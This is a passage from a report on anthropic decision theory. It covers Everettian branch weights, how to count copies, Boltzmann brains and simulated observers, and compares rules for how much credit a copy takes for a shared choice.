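A branch weight is hard to interpret as a probability if you know that both results will happen. Saunders thinks you should still feel uncertain before the measurement, because you can't expect to see up and down at once and so must expect to become one successor or the other. Greaves disagrees, arguing that uncertainty requires ignorance of some fact, and you already know that one successor will see up and another down. She concludes that you should expect to see each result, though not both together.

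Greaves thinks the weights measure how much you should care about each successor, and in later work she calls this a "caring measure". You ordinarily plan for one future self because of how that self will be related to you. If several future people will be related to you in that way, you have reason to care about all of them, and you need some way to balance their interests.

In her example, you can sign a form before a spin measurement. If you sign, your up successor has to eat olives, which you hate, and your down successor gets chocolate. If you don't, neither gets anything. If the olives are worth −1 and the chocolate +1, signing is worth the weight of the down branch minus the weight of the up branch. For our electron that is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so you shouldn't sign.

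You can also reach this answer by considering your successors after the measurement but before they look. They really are uncertain about which branch they are in, and you could work out what they would want and choose it now. Greaves accepts this argument but thinks it hides the real reason, which is that you care more about one successor than the other. You would have that reason even if each of them saw the result immediately.

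In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch tried to prove that any rational person would care about what happens in each branch in proportion to its squared amplitude, and Wallace developed the proof. Its main step, applied to our electron, goes like this.

If two branches have equal amplitudes, nothing relevant distinguishes them, so you should care about them equally. Now suppose that before measuring the electron, you connect it to a second system, so that the up part divides into nine parts of weight 0.1 each and the down part, also of weight 0.1, stays whole. You see up in nine of the ten equally weighted parts, so 9/10 of your concern should go to the up outcome.

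You could also have measured the electron directly, without the second system. Deutsch assumes that a rational person doesn't care how a measurement is made as long as it measures the same thing on the same state and leads to the same rewards. Wallace calls this *measurement neutrality*. Given this assumption, up gets 9/10 in the direct measurement too.

Greaves shows what is wrong with the last step. Somebody who cares equally about every successor would agree that "up" deserves a weight of 9/10 if nine of her ten successors see it, but would give it 1/2 if she has only two successors and one sees it. She cares how the measurement is done because it affects how many successors she has, so measurement neutrality assumes that she is wrong. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) similarly objects to a version of the proof that assumes "equivalence", the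 principle that equally weighted results deserve equal treatment. The paper argues that this principle already amounts to the Born rule.

The dispute isn't mainly about the mathematics. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) finds the proof mostly correct, with a few problems that look fixable. In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, Wallace (2009) argues that critics ask for more justification here than they do elsewhere. Ordinary decision theorists just assume that if you know a coin's objective chance of landing heads, you should bet accordingly.

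Greaves thinks that caring equally about every successor is incoherent, because there is no definite number of successors. This seems to me the best argument for using the weights, but it doesn't prove that they are the only possible measure. The philosopher David Albert suggested a deliberately silly alternative, which is to care about each successor in proportion to her branch's weight multiplied by how fat she is. Defenders of the proof answer that your aims would then conflict with your successors'. You would want a successor who had won some money to eat a large dinner so that her winnings counted for more, though she would have no reason to eat it. Greaves ends up accepting the Born rule as a basic principle of rational concern, supported by the difficulty of finding a decent rival.

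### How much experience a computer holds

Unlike quantum branches, ordinary copies don't have amplitudes. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky asks whether someone who runs on three processors has three times as much experience as someone who runs on one. He also imagines the Ebborians, whose brains are flat sheets that can each split into two thinner sheets.

Bostrom argues that two brains in exactly the same state produce two experiences, not one. Otherwise, in a universe so large that every possible brain state occurs somewhere, nobody could add to the amount of pain by hurting someone, because that pain would already exist. He also concludes that in a computer with unreliable parts, or with circuits that only partly run in parallel, the number of identical experiences need not be a whole number.

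It is attractive to say that an Ebborian halfway through splitting has a fractional number of experiences, between one and two. She began as one person and will end as two, and it would be strange if the second experience appeared when the knife cut one particular fibre.

We still need to know what the fraction depends on. If the amount of experience depends on the thickness of the brain, splitting the brain doesn't change it, since two thin sheets have the same total thickness as one thick one. If it depends on the number of separate circuits, splitting doubles it. The two halves process the same signals before and after the cut, so neither would report any difference, and we can't find out whether a thicker computer holds more experience by asking the person who runs on it.

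### Weight by simplicity of description

In the late 1990s, Wei Dai used his mailing list to propose another way to weigh copies. In his proposal, a computer that can run any program reads random 0s and 1s as its program. Each program *L* bits long comes up with probability 2<sup>−*L*</sup>. The weight of an experience is the total probability of all the programs that print a description of it. This way of weighting outputs is called the *universal distribution*.

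People who apply it to copies usually assume that the shortest program has two parts, one that describes a world and one that locates the copy in that world. If locating one copy takes 10 bits and locating another takes 13, the first has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the second.

The main argument for giving more weight to copies with shorter descriptions is that it extends the usual preference for simple theories to theories about who you are. This weighting also works in an infinite universe, where you can't give infinitely many copies equal shares. Copies that take longer and longer descriptions to locate can have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Some supporters hope it will explain why a thick computer counts for more than a thin one, because a larger object might be easier to locate.

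But no general method can find the shortest program for every experience, and the answer also depends on which computer you start with. So it is hard to check what the universal distribution implies about thick computers or similar cases.

It can also lead to strange bets. Suppose there is one copy in Room 1 and one in Room 2, and Room 1 takes two fewer bits to describe. The copy in Room 1 then has four times the weight of the other, and each copy gives herself a probability of 4/5 of being in Room 1. Both will pay 75p for a coupon worth £1 in Room 1. Together they spend £1.50 and get £1 back, so they lose 50p every time.

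A defender could say that the copy in Room 1 matters four times as much. Her gain of 25p then outweighs the other copy's loss of 75p, since 4/5 × 25p − 1/5 × 75p = +5p. We accept the same reasoning about quantum branches, where the weights match the frequencies that physicists observe. It is harder to accept that somebody's losses matter less because her room has a longer description. Wei Dai himself later gave up the proposal.

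### Winning the lottery by making copies

*The Anthropic Trilemma* tests whether someone could deliberately increase her own measure. In its example, you are a computer program with a ticket in a quantum lottery. The ticket wins in some branch, but the odds against it are a billion to one. You suspend yourself before the draw. If you win, your computer makes a trillion copies of you, wakes them for ten seconds to enjoy the news, and merges them back into one. If you lose, it wakes you without making any copies.

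If a trillion copies have a trillion times as much experience, the measure of winning during those ten seconds is 10<sup>−9</sup> × 10<sup>12</sup> = 1,000, compared with about 1 for losing. So it seems you should be 99.9% sure of waking up to good news. Once you have won, merging the copies won't make you lose, so you should apparently expect to be rich from then on.

Yudkowsky is reluctant to accept that anyone can control her luck this way. When he described the problem to Bostrom, Bostrom suggested that you should expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen. This breaks an ordinary rule of probability:

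P(win at 15 s) = P(win at 15 s, given win at 5 s) × P(win at 5 s) + P(win at 15 s, given loss at 5 s) × P(loss at 5 s)

The right-hand side is about 1 × 0.999 + 0 × 0.001 = 0.999, but Bostrom's answer for the left-hand side is about one in a billion.

You could avoid the problem by denying that you will, in any sense, be yourself in five seconds rather than Britney Spears. Yudkowsky can't quite believe this. A selfish person who believed it could jump off a cliff and think that somebody else would hit the ground. You could instead deny that identical copies add any experience, but the copies wouldn't be identical if the computer showed each one a slightly different scene and had them forget it before they merged.

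Yudkowsky notes that quantum measure doesn't cause this problem. If you split into a trillion quantum branches and then merged them, your total measure would stay the same. He doesn't see how a similar rule could work for computers, where the number of processors can go up or down. Dividing a person's measure among her copies would also have an unpleasant result, since hurting one of a trillion copies would count for only a trillionth as much as hurting her before she was copied.

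The problem looks less mysterious if we ask what the copies change about a decision. Suppose the prize is money for a charity, paid once. The plan to buy a ticket is then worth a billionth of the prize minus the price, with or without the trillion copies. Now suppose that everyone who wakes can buy a 99p coupon on the charity's behalf before she sees the result, and that each coupon pays the charity £1 if the ticket won. A plan to buy gains it a penny per copy if you win:

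10<sup>−9</sup> × 10<sup>12</sup> × £0.01 − £0.99 = about +£9

So the copies make a bet worthwhile if it pays separately for each of them, just as Beauty's second waking did, but they don't make the lottery ticket any more valuable. Someone who wakes and hasn't seen the screen can reasonably think she is probably a winner, but that doesn't mean the person who bought the ticket was likely to win.

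This leaves open what you should anticipate. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether somebody who expects to be tortured in an hour should make many copies who won't be, to make the torture a smaller part of what she anticipates. The copies wouldn't reduce the amount of torture, so she has no reason to make them if all she wants is less of it. But most people also want it not to happen to *them*. Twelve years later, the same reader wrote that he wasn't aware of any significant progress.

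### Where measure belongs in the calculation

Whatever measure turns out to be, a copy has to decide where to use it. The following calculation, which is original to this report, extends the results about equal copies to copies of unequal measure.

Suppose all the copies have the same evidence and will choose alike. World *w* has probability P(*w*), and copy *i* in that world has measure *m<sub>i</sub>*. If the copies accept an offer instead of refusing it, a common fund gains V(*w*). Before anyone knows anything, accepting is worth:

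Σ P(*w*) × V(*w*), added up over all the worlds

Now take the point of view of one copy. Suppose her credence that she is copy *i* of world *w* is P(*w*) × *m<sub>i</sub>* / Z, where Z makes all the credences add up to 1. If she is that copy, she credits her choice with a share *r<sub>i</sub>* of the fund's gain. She values accepting at:

(1/Z) × Σ P(*w*) × V(*w*) × S(*w*), where S(*w*) = Σ *m<sub>i</sub>* × *r<sub>i</sub>*, added up over the copies in *w*

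This has the same sign as the original value for every offer only if S(*w*) is the same positive number in every world. If S is larger in one world than in another, someone can always design an offer that wins a little in the first world and loses slightly more in the second, so that it looks good to the copies even though it is a bad plan.

For example, suppose that heads gives you one copy of measure 1, and tails gives you two copies of measure 0.9 and 0.1. It might seem natural for each copy to take credit in proportion to her measure. On heads, S is then 1 × 1 = 1. On tails it is:

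0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Tails therefore counts for 18% less than it should. Let the coin be fair, and suppose that accepting gains the fund 90p on heads and loses it £1 on tails. As a plan, this loses 5p on average. But each copy works out:

1/2 × 90p × 1 − 1/2 × 100p × 0.82 = +4p

She accepts because she has used measure twice, once in her belief about which copy she is and once in the credit she takes. These are the possible combinations:

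| What her belief counts | The credit she takes | S on heads | S on tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | The whole effect | 1 | 1 |
| Measure | Her share by measure | 1 | 0.82 |
| Measure | An equal share | 1 | 0.5 |
| Heads | The whole effect | 1 | 2 |
| Heads | Her share by measure | 1 | 1 |
| Heads | An equal share | 1 | 1 |

If she weights her beliefs by measure, both copies on tails must take the same credit, even though one has nine times the measure of the other. Here each takes credit for the whole effect, because the total measure is 1 on both heads and tails. If the total differed between worlds, each copy would take credit for the whole effect divided by her world's total measure. When every copy has measure 1, this is divided responsibility. If she instead counts the copies equally in her beliefs, she can divide the credit by measure, because measure then enters the calculation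 only once.

The mistake is worse with quantum branches because their number is arbitrary. If you describe the branch of weight 0.9 as nine branches of weight 0.1, S on tails falls from 0.82 to 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The copies then hardly care what happens on tails, even though nothing in the world has changed.

The condition assumes that every world contains at least one copy and that her choice doesn't affect the total measure. The absent-minded driver problem violates the second assumption. The condition also allows her to care about some copies more than others. If each copy on tails gets a meal worth 10, she can value the meals at 20 by counting people, or at 10 by weighting them by measure. How she values them depends on what she wants, so it belongs in V(*w*).

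### When most of your measure accepts

The copies so far have all made the same choice, but a quantum device can make them act differently. Suppose you can either walk away from a game or press a button. If you press it, the device measures our electron. In the up branches, which have a total weight of 0.9, it accepts an offer for you and a charity gains £100. In the down branches, which have a total weight of 0.1, it refuses the offer and the charity loses £1,000. You care about the charity in every branch, in proportion to the branch's weight.

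If you press the button, what have you decided? These are three possible descriptions, with the payoff that each one suggests:

| Description | Payoff |
|---|---|
| "I accepted" | £100 |
| "Most of me accepted" | 0.9 × £100 = £90 |
| "I chose the 0.9 to 0.1 split" | 0.9 × £100 − 0.1 × £1,000 = −£10 |

Walking away has a payoff of zero, so you should press the button if you use either of the first two payoffs, but not if you use the third.

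Successors can truthfully say "I accepted" in the up branches and "I refused" in the down branches, though all of them come from the same press of the button. "Most of me accepted" is also true and reflects the weights, but it leaves out what happened to the rest of you, which matters more in this game. Before the measurement, you chose the split. In general, if a fraction *q* of your measure will accept, pressing is worth £100 × *q* − £1,000 × (1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

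Using measure twice would hide the problem. Suppose you have pressed the button but don't know which branch you are in. You give yourself a probability of 0.9 of having accepted. If you also multiply each result by the share of your measure that produced it, you get:

0.9 × 0.9 × £100 − 0.1 × 0.1 × £1,000 = +£71

You would think you had done the charity a favour, when on average you had cost it £10.

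None of this requires many worlds. If only one result happened, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, pressing the button would have an expected value of −£10. Wallace points out that somebody who weights branches by the Born rule will always make the same bets as somebody who treats the same numbers as ordinary chances. He also notes that a person who loses a bet can still think it was right to make it, given what she knew. Similarly, your successor in an up branch can be pleased about the £100 and still think you shouldn't have pressed.

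Ordinary decisions may split too, since Wallace thinks that small quantum events constantly grow into differences we can see. Suppose you can accept the offer yourself, without the device, and your resolve fails in only a millionth of your measure. Saying "I accepted" then overstates the payoff by 0.000001 × £1,100, or about a tenth of a penny. You can ignore the minority whenever its share of your measure, multiplied by the difference its choice makes, is small compared with what is at stake.

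In the game with the button, no branch affects another, so a split is never better than the best single answer. Copies in the same world can do better by differing. Suppose a thick computer and a thin one both run you, with measures of 0.9 and 0.1, and a charity gets £10 if both accept, nothing if both refuse and £30 if their answers differ. A device tells the thick one to accept and the thin one to refuse, and both obey. "Most of me accepted" is true again, but the charity gets £30, not the £10 for accepting or nine-tenths of it. It would also get £30 if the measures were equal, because the payment depends on what each computer answers and not on how much experience it holds.

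## Boltzmann brains and simulations: copies whose choices change little

The thin computer held only a tenth of your measure, but its answer still affected how much the charity got. On some theories of the universe, most of your measure belongs to copies whose answers affect nothing, because they form by chance and fall apart almost at once.

A *Boltzmann brain* is a conscious arrangement of matter that forms at random. Yudkowsky gives the history in *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains*. In 1895 Ignaz Schütz, assistant to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, wondered whether the order we see was a chance fluctuation in a universe where matter and heat had otherwise spread out evenly. Arthur Eddington objected in 1931 that small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones. If order comes from chance, a lone solar system should appear far more often than a sky full of galaxies,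 and a lone brain should appear more often still.

Modern cosmology has revived the problem. According to Maggiani's *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, most observers with our evidence will be random fluctuations if the standard model of the universe holds for ever. Brian Tomasik explains in *Anthropics without Reference Classes* that empty space seems likely to go on fluctuating long after the last star has died, so any region of space contains a finite number of evolved copies of you and an infinite number of accidental ones. But the physicist Sean Carroll and his colleagues doubt that quiet empty space would produce brains at all, and one of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that such space may not last long enough.

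Yudkowsky argues that most Boltzmann brains would experience chaos, so the orderly letters in front of you are strong evidence against any theory on which most brains are Boltzmann brains. But a brain that experiences chaos isn't a copy of you, and Boltzmann brains could still be the majority of the brains that see exactly what you see.

Elga describes a further difficulty in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*. If a theory convinces you that you are probably a Boltzmann brain, you should also think your memories of the evidence for it formed at random, which leaves you with no reason to believe it. Carroll, quoted in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains* (2024), recommends giving such theories a probability of zero or close to zero from the start. Maggiani thinks this has serious problems and would rather treat the standard model as reliable only within certain limits. But you can ask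 how to choose if such a theory is true without deciding whether to believe it.

### Measure without influence

Suppose that evolved people have one millionth of your measure and Boltzmann brains have the rest. You are about to tell a bank which of two donations to collect for a charity. Donation A is worth £1,000,000 and donation B is worth £400,000. An evolved copy's instruction reaches the bank. A Boltzmann brain has no bank, and it disappears before it can finish the sentence. Averaged over all your measure, the options are worth:

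A: 0.000001 × £1,000,000 + 0.999999 × £0 = £1

B: 0.000001 × £400,000 + 0.999999 × £0 = £0.40

A is better by 60p. If the evolved copies had only a trillionth of your measure, both amounts would be a million times smaller, but A would still be worth two and a half times as much as B. In general, if a fraction *e* of your measure can affect the outcome, and A is better than B by V for those copies, the advantage of A is:

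*e* × V + (1 − *e*) × 0 = *e* × V

If V is positive, this is positive too, however small *e* is. You can be 99.9999% sure that you are a Boltzmann brain and still have to choose exactly as you would if you were sure that you weren't.

If there are infinitely many Boltzmann brains and only finitely many evolved copies, *e* is zero and both donations seem worthless. This happens because the formula averages over an infinite total. If you instead add up the differences your choice makes, the charity gets £600,000 more under A for each evolved copy and nothing more for each Boltzmann brain.

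Tomasik uses the same idea to defend acting on scientific results. Astronomers have measured the radiation left over from the early universe at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a large enough universe, a few freak observers get this reading where the true figure is 3.1. Tomasik says "you" are all the copies with this reading, and you should act as if it is right. This lets the normal copies do something useful, and the freak ones vanish too soon for the mistake to hurt them much.

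A Boltzmann brain's choices change little, which is a reason to act as if you weren't one, but not a reason to believe you aren't. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that you should believe it too, because a Boltzmann brain gains nothing from knowing what it is. The reply was that you won't win the lottery just because it would be useful to believe you will.

The powerless copies matter again if the act helps or harms them. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar's remark that if you think you are Napoleon, you should act like Napoleon even if everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, since your actions matter a lot if you are right. This is good advice if the patients' orders have no effect. But if the staff sedate anyone who gives orders, the harm to thousands of patients might outweigh the benefit to the real Napoleon.

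Suppose choosing A takes five seconds of unpleasant mental arithmetic, and the Boltzmann brains last just long enough to suffer it. You would give up £1 of the charity's money to spare one copy the effort. A's advantage is now 60p − £1 = −40p, so you should choose B. If the evolved copies had a hundred-thousandth of your measure instead of a millionth, A's advantage would be £6 − £1 = £5, and you should choose A. So *e* now affects what you should do.

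### Thinking happy thoughts

Armstrong considers an act that affects only how the copies feel. In *Boltzmann brain decision theory*, he asks whether you have a duty to be as happy as possible so that your Boltzmann brain copies will be happy too. You may not be able to cheer yourself up just by thinking, but you can certainly make yourself sad, so you could at least avoid doing that.

He thinks this reasoning is wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 Boltzmann brains that each exist for an instant, and that 500 are happy and 500 are sad. Whether you think a happy thought or a sad one determines which brains count as your copies, but 500 brains are happy either way.

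Armstrong compares this to a puzzle about blackmail. A reliable predictor sends you a letter, but only if what it says is true. The letter says that either your house has termites or you will pay £1,000, but not both. If you get the letter and pay, you can conclude that your house has no termites. But your choice to pay affects only whether you get the letter, not whether you have termites.

Armstrong reaches a different answer for copies who live long enough to choose. He says such a brain must last at least a second or so, and that its decision must affect what it feels next. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 brains start in the state you are in just before you choose, and then think whatever you think. The other 900 are momentary, half of them happy and half sad. If you choose the happy thought, 450 + 100 = 550 brains are happy, compared with only 450 if you choose the sad one. Armstrong accepts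 that if you want as much happiness as possible, you then have a strong reason to cheer up.

A causal decision theorist would weigh this by her probability P of being a Boltzmann brain. Armstrong's formula for the value of an act *a* is:

P × H<sub>B</sub>(*a*) + (1 − P) × (U(*a*) + H(*a*))

H<sub>B</sub> is her happiness if she is a Boltzmann brain, H is her happiness if she isn't, and U is the value of everything else she achieves in the ordinary world. He prefers *functional decision theory*, a relative of updateless decision theory in which you choose what your decision procedure does wherever it runs. You add up the happiness of every brain that would do what you do, weighting each by the probability that it exists. The total can outweigh everything else even if you are almost certain that you aren't a Boltzmann brain.

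But Armstrong thinks you should cheer yourself up for this reason only while you are thinking about the problem. Becoming a more cheerful person in general won't help any Boltzmann brains, because it only changes which of them resemble you.

One of his readers, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that you should always think happy thoughts. He argued that simpler minds have more measure and that yours is probably one of the simpler ones. Some brains will be happy and some sad whatever you do, but the largest group will do what you do, so you should make that group happy.

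Suppose 100 brains last long enough to choose. Sixty of them run your decision procedure because it is the simplest, and half of the other 40 are happy. If your procedure produces a happy thought, 80 brains are happy, and if it produces a sad one, only 20 are. Kokotajlo is right about this case. But suppose 30 of the 60 were always going to think a happy thought and the other 30 a sad one, and you find out which kind you are by choosing. Then 50 of the 100 are happy whatever you choose. Having a lot of measure makes your choice more important only if the same brains would choose as you do whichever option you picked, and this is never true of momentary brains.

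Kokotajlo's argument also depends on which minds have the most measure. He added that he should perhaps have said "higher-entropy" instead of "simpler". Higher entropy means more disorder, and a disordered brain is usually harder to describe than an orderly one, so the two versions of his argument may favour different minds.

His advice to think happy thoughts all the time seems harder to defend. When you aren't thinking about Boltzmann brains, you can follow it only by habit, and habits take time to form. A brain that lasts ten seconds forms by chance either with the habit or without it, and practising this year won't change how many such brains have it. Armstrong seems to be right about this.

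Another reader objected that Boltzmann brains aren't rational, since they are as likely to have false thoughts as true ones. A brain like that might match your choice by accident, but it would have done the same whatever you chose, so its slope is zero in the terms of Dorothea's problem.

### Real and simulated copies who make one choice

Simulated copies can have more influence than Boltzmann brains, because they may live for years among other simulated people whom they can help. In his simulation argument, Bostrom claims that if many civilizations become able to simulate people like us, and use even a small part of their computing power to do so, most people with experiences like ours are in simulations.

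In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing future suffering, Tomasik asks whether an altruist who might be simulated should help people and animals alive today or try to improve the far future. He expects most simulations of Earth to be short, because the same computer can run many short ones instead of one long one. Efforts to improve the far future then succeed only on unsimulated Earths, but helping those alive today also does some good in the simulations.

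In his example, there are three simulated Earths for every real one, with a copy of you on each. Let E be the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two, measured in years of human life. Let N be the amount of experience that an average civilization's computers will eventually produce, which is 6.5 times E. To begin with, suppose that a year of life is equally valuable and equally easy to improve whenever it happens.

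If you think of yourself as one of the four copies, you have a 1/4 chance of being on the real Earth. If you think of yourself as all four, you add up what they achieve together:

| | Far-future work | Short-term help | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are one of the copies | 1/4 × 6.5E = 1.625E | E | 1.625 |
| You are all of the copies | 6.5E | 4E | 1.625 |

The ratios agree for the same reason that Beauty's two prices are both 67p. If you multiplied the far-future work by 1/4 and also counted short-term help four times, you would count the simulated copies twice, get a ratio of about 0.41, and wrongly prefer short-term help.

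Tomasik then adds two more quantities. T is how much more it matters to influence a year of experience in the far future, which might be more intense or easier to shape. D is a discount for the difficulty of having a predictable effect so far ahead. If P is the share of your copies who aren't simulated, the ratio of far-future to short-term benefit is:

P × N × T × D / E

It looks as if you could make this as large as you like by imagining a bigger future. But a civilization with more computing power can also run more simulations, which lowers P. Let F be the fraction of its computing that it spends simulating planets that are about to colonize space, as ours may be. If civilizations simulate each kind of planet in proportion to how common it really is, then P = E / (E + F × N), and the ratio becomes:

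T × D / (E/N + F)

However large N is, this can't be more than T × D / F. Tomasik fills in some rough numbers:

| Quantity | His estimate | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| T | 10<sup>4</sup> | A tiny part of future experience may be 100 million times as intense as ours |
| D | 10<sup>−3</sup> | We may do harm by mistake, and later generations may undo our work |
| F | 10<sup>−6</sup> | Perhaps 1 part in 10,000 goes to simulating ancestors, and 1% of that to this period |
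| E/N | below 10<sup>−30</sup> | The far future could contain an enormous amount of experience |

Far-future work comes out 10<sup>7</sup> times as valuable as short-term help. Without simulations, it would be at least 10<sup>31</sup> times as valuable. Tomasik thinks the far future probably still matters more, but by much less than people who ignore simulations suppose.

F is the least certain of these numbers. Tomasik says it could be close to 1 or below 10<sup>−15</sup>, so the ratio would be anywhere from about 10 to more than 10<sup>16</sup>. If he is right about T and D, far-future work is better whatever F is, and short-term help can be better only if T × D is less than F.

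Tomasik argues that a small chance of such simulations is enough if you count all your copies, even though you can affect the whole future if nobody runs them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that F is 10<sup>−6</sup>, a 99% chance that it is zero, and N/E is 10<sup>30</sup>. If there are simulations, you have 10<sup>24</sup> simulated copies for every real one, so on average short-term help is worth 0.01 × 10<sup>24</sup> × E = 10<sup>22</sup>E for each real copy. Far-future work is worth 10<sup>31</sup>E, which is only 10<sup>9</sup> times as much.

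The two ways of thinking about yourself can now disagree. A causal decision theorist who uses SSA thinks she has a 99% chance of being on a real Earth, so the ratio stays at about 10<sup>31</sup>. If she uses SIA, the possibility of so many copies makes her almost certain that she is simulated, and her ratio is 10<sup>9</sup>, the same as for somebody who counts all her copies. This disagreement didn't appear in the example with four Earths because the number of simulations was known.

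Some simulated copies have less influence than this. A simulation might contain only one detailed mind, or only the guests at a single party, so a copy who donates to people in another country may help nobody. Other copies might unintentionally affect more than their own surroundings. For example, reducing the number of wild animals to prevent suffering might free up computing power that the simulators use to simulate more animals elsewhere. Weighting copies by simplicity might also give simulated copies less weight, since their locations take longer to describe, but Tomasik notes that this could reduce the weight of far-future minds as well.

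### Must every copy get equal credence?

We have assumed that copies with equal measure deserve equal credence. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) questions this. If you give every position in a world the same initial probability, you can't accept that most people with your evidence are Boltzmann brains, or that most are in simulations, and still think you are an ordinary person.

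One option is to give less probability to being somebody who is massively deceived. One reason is that many arguments for trusting your own senses don't apply to anybody else's. For example, you may have to trust yourself in order to investigate anything at all, but you don't have to trust everyone who shares your evidence. Another reason is that giving equal credence to being each person who shares your evidence has odd results. If engineers were about to build machines that fed people false experiences, you might have to be confident that the machines would fail or that humanity would end first.

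Suppose you give each deceived copy a tenth of the probability of an undeceived one. This causes trouble even in ordinary situations. You have your eyes closed and know that you will see a red wall when you open them, but there is a 1% chance that trick lighting will make it look red. On the version of the view closest to SIA, nobody is deceived yet, so your probability of a trick is 1%. Once you see red, it falls to:

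(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99) = about 0.1%

You knew you would see red whether or not there was a trick, so you could make yourself more confident that the lighting was normal just by opening your eyes. You could avoid this by discounting a person's whole life if she is ever deceived, but then your beliefs about some future coin tosses wouldn't match the coins' chances.

A version based on SSA has a similar problem. Somebody sees a green room on Monday and dies. After that, a fair coin determines whether the person who exists on Tuesday is deceived (heads) or not (tails). With the same discount, the person on Monday should give heads a probability of 20/31, or about 65%, although nobody has tossed the coin yet. Dogramaci and colleagues also can't find a satisfactory definition of "deceived", and they don't say whether to accept the bias.

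The bias doesn't affect the choice between the two donations alone, because A is better for any *e* above zero, but it matters when choosing A also means doing unpleasant arithmetic. With a discount of one tenth, a causal decision theorist's probability of being an evolved copy rises from a millionth to about a hundred-thousandth. A then seems £5 better instead of 40p worse, so all her copies choose it. But the discount doesn't change how many Boltzmann brains suffer, and the plan still does more harm than good by her own standards.

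She could avoid the mistake by multiplying a deceived copy's discomfort by ten, which would cancel the discount. Or she could say that a deceived copy's discomfort matters only a tenth as much as an undeceived copy's, but the arguments for trusting your own senses are no reason to care less about people whose senses mislead them.

The discount also makes Tomasik's two calculations give different results. If the simulated people count as deceived, your probability of being on the real Earth rises from 1/4 to 1/1.3, or about 77%. Far-future work then seems five times as valuable as short-term help if you think of yourself as one copy, but still only 1.625 times as valuable if you add up what all four copies achieve.

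## Can one rule cover all the cases?

Most of the copies who chose badly in these cases combined a reasonable belief about who they were with a reasonable view of what their choice achieved. So we can't test a definition of "effectively deciding" until we know which beliefs go with it. Here are five candidates, each with the beliefs that suit it best:

- *Own act.* Your choice settles only what your own copy does. You hold everyone else's acts fixed and use SIA to work out which copy you might be.
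- *Exact copies.* Your choice settles what every copy with exactly your evidence does, and you count the whole result. You use the version of SSA that divides each world's probability only among copies who share your evidence.
- *Equal share.* You and everyone whose choice must match yours settle the result together. If there are *n* of you in a world, you take credit for 1/*n* of what happens there. You use SIA.
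- *Slope.* Somebody else's act counts by how far it varies with yours. You depart from a plan only if Σ *n*(*s*) × *k*(*s*) × *d*(*s*) is positive, added up over every situation *s* in which somebody acts. Here *n* is the expected number of times the situation arises, *k* is the slope of that person's probability of acting in some way against yours (1 for you and your exact copies), and *d* is the gain if that one act changes and everyone otherwise keeps to the plan.
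- *Policy.* You choose the policy with the highest expected value under the original probabilities of the worlds. You need no belief about which copy you are, and no single copy's choice gets a weight.

In the table, "right" means that the rule leads the copies to the plan they would have chosen beforehand. "Can stick" means that the rule allows the best plan but also a worse one.

| Case | Own act | Exact copies | Equal share | Slope | Policy |
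|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant duplicates | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Sleeping Beauty's coupon | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Nine deciders | Can stick | Can stick | Right | Can stick | Right |
| Absent-minded driver | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Calculator | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Dorothea and Theodora | Wrong | Wrong | No answer | Can stick | Right |
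| Unequal measure | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Boltzmann brains | Right if finite | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |

### Where the rules fail

Under the own-act rule, each duplicate should keep his $1,000 and Dorothea should defect, because neither a duplicate nor Dorothea can cause what the other person does. Dorothea should also defect under the exact-copies rule, since Theodora isn't an exact copy. The equal-share rule gives her no answer, because it doesn't explain how to divide an outcome with someone whose choice depends only partly on yours. The slope rule allows her best plan, but it also allows her to defect every time, and it gives no answer if the dependence function jumps.

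If the nine deciders all expect one another to say yea, none of them gains by switching alone, so the own-act and slope rules leave them saying yea. The exact-copies rule doesn't help either, because the deciders know their own names and so aren't exact copies. A decider who counted the others anyway would again value yea at $910.

The driver who takes an equal share drives on with probability 0.53 instead of 2/3, because his choice affects how many exits he reaches. (The own-act and slope rules get this case right only if he can randomize.)

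For unequal measure, suppose that heads gives you one copy of measure 1 and tails gives you two, of measure 0.9 and 0.1. Each copy who accepts an offer gains a common fund 90p on heads and loses it 50p on tails. As a plan, accepting is worth 1/2 × 90p − 1/2 × 100p = −5p. But a copy who weights her beliefs by measure and counts only her own acceptance works out:

1/2 × 90p − 1/2 × (0.9 × 50p + 0.1 × 50p) = +20p

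An equal share of the £1 loss is also 50p, so the equal-share rule goes wrong in the same way. Both rules give the right answer if she counts the copies equally in her beliefs, but then her beliefs can't depend on the copies' measure, even under a theory that makes it unequal.

With Boltzmann brains, the exact-copies and equal-share rules count the happy thoughts of momentary brains as your doing, although 500 out of 1,000 are happy whatever you think. You could answer that momentary brains aren't copies because they don't reason, but then the rule depends on a further decision about who counts as a copy. The own-act rule fails if there are infinitely many brains and only finitely many evolved people, because every donation then looks worthless.

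Even the easy rows are easy only because of the beliefs in the list. A halfer who counts only her own act pays 50p for the coupon instead of 67p. Under the exact-copies rule, you refuse the calculator bet only because the probability of X stays at 1/2 after you read "true". If you raise it to 99%, you accept.

Of the four rules that assign credit, the slope rule comes closest to covering every case, since it never rejects the best plan. The policy rule is right in every row because the table uses it as the standard, so its record is not evidence for it. DiGiovanni thinks an evidential decision theorist should update and then act on the updated beliefs, and would therefore mark several rows differently.

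### Being all of your copies

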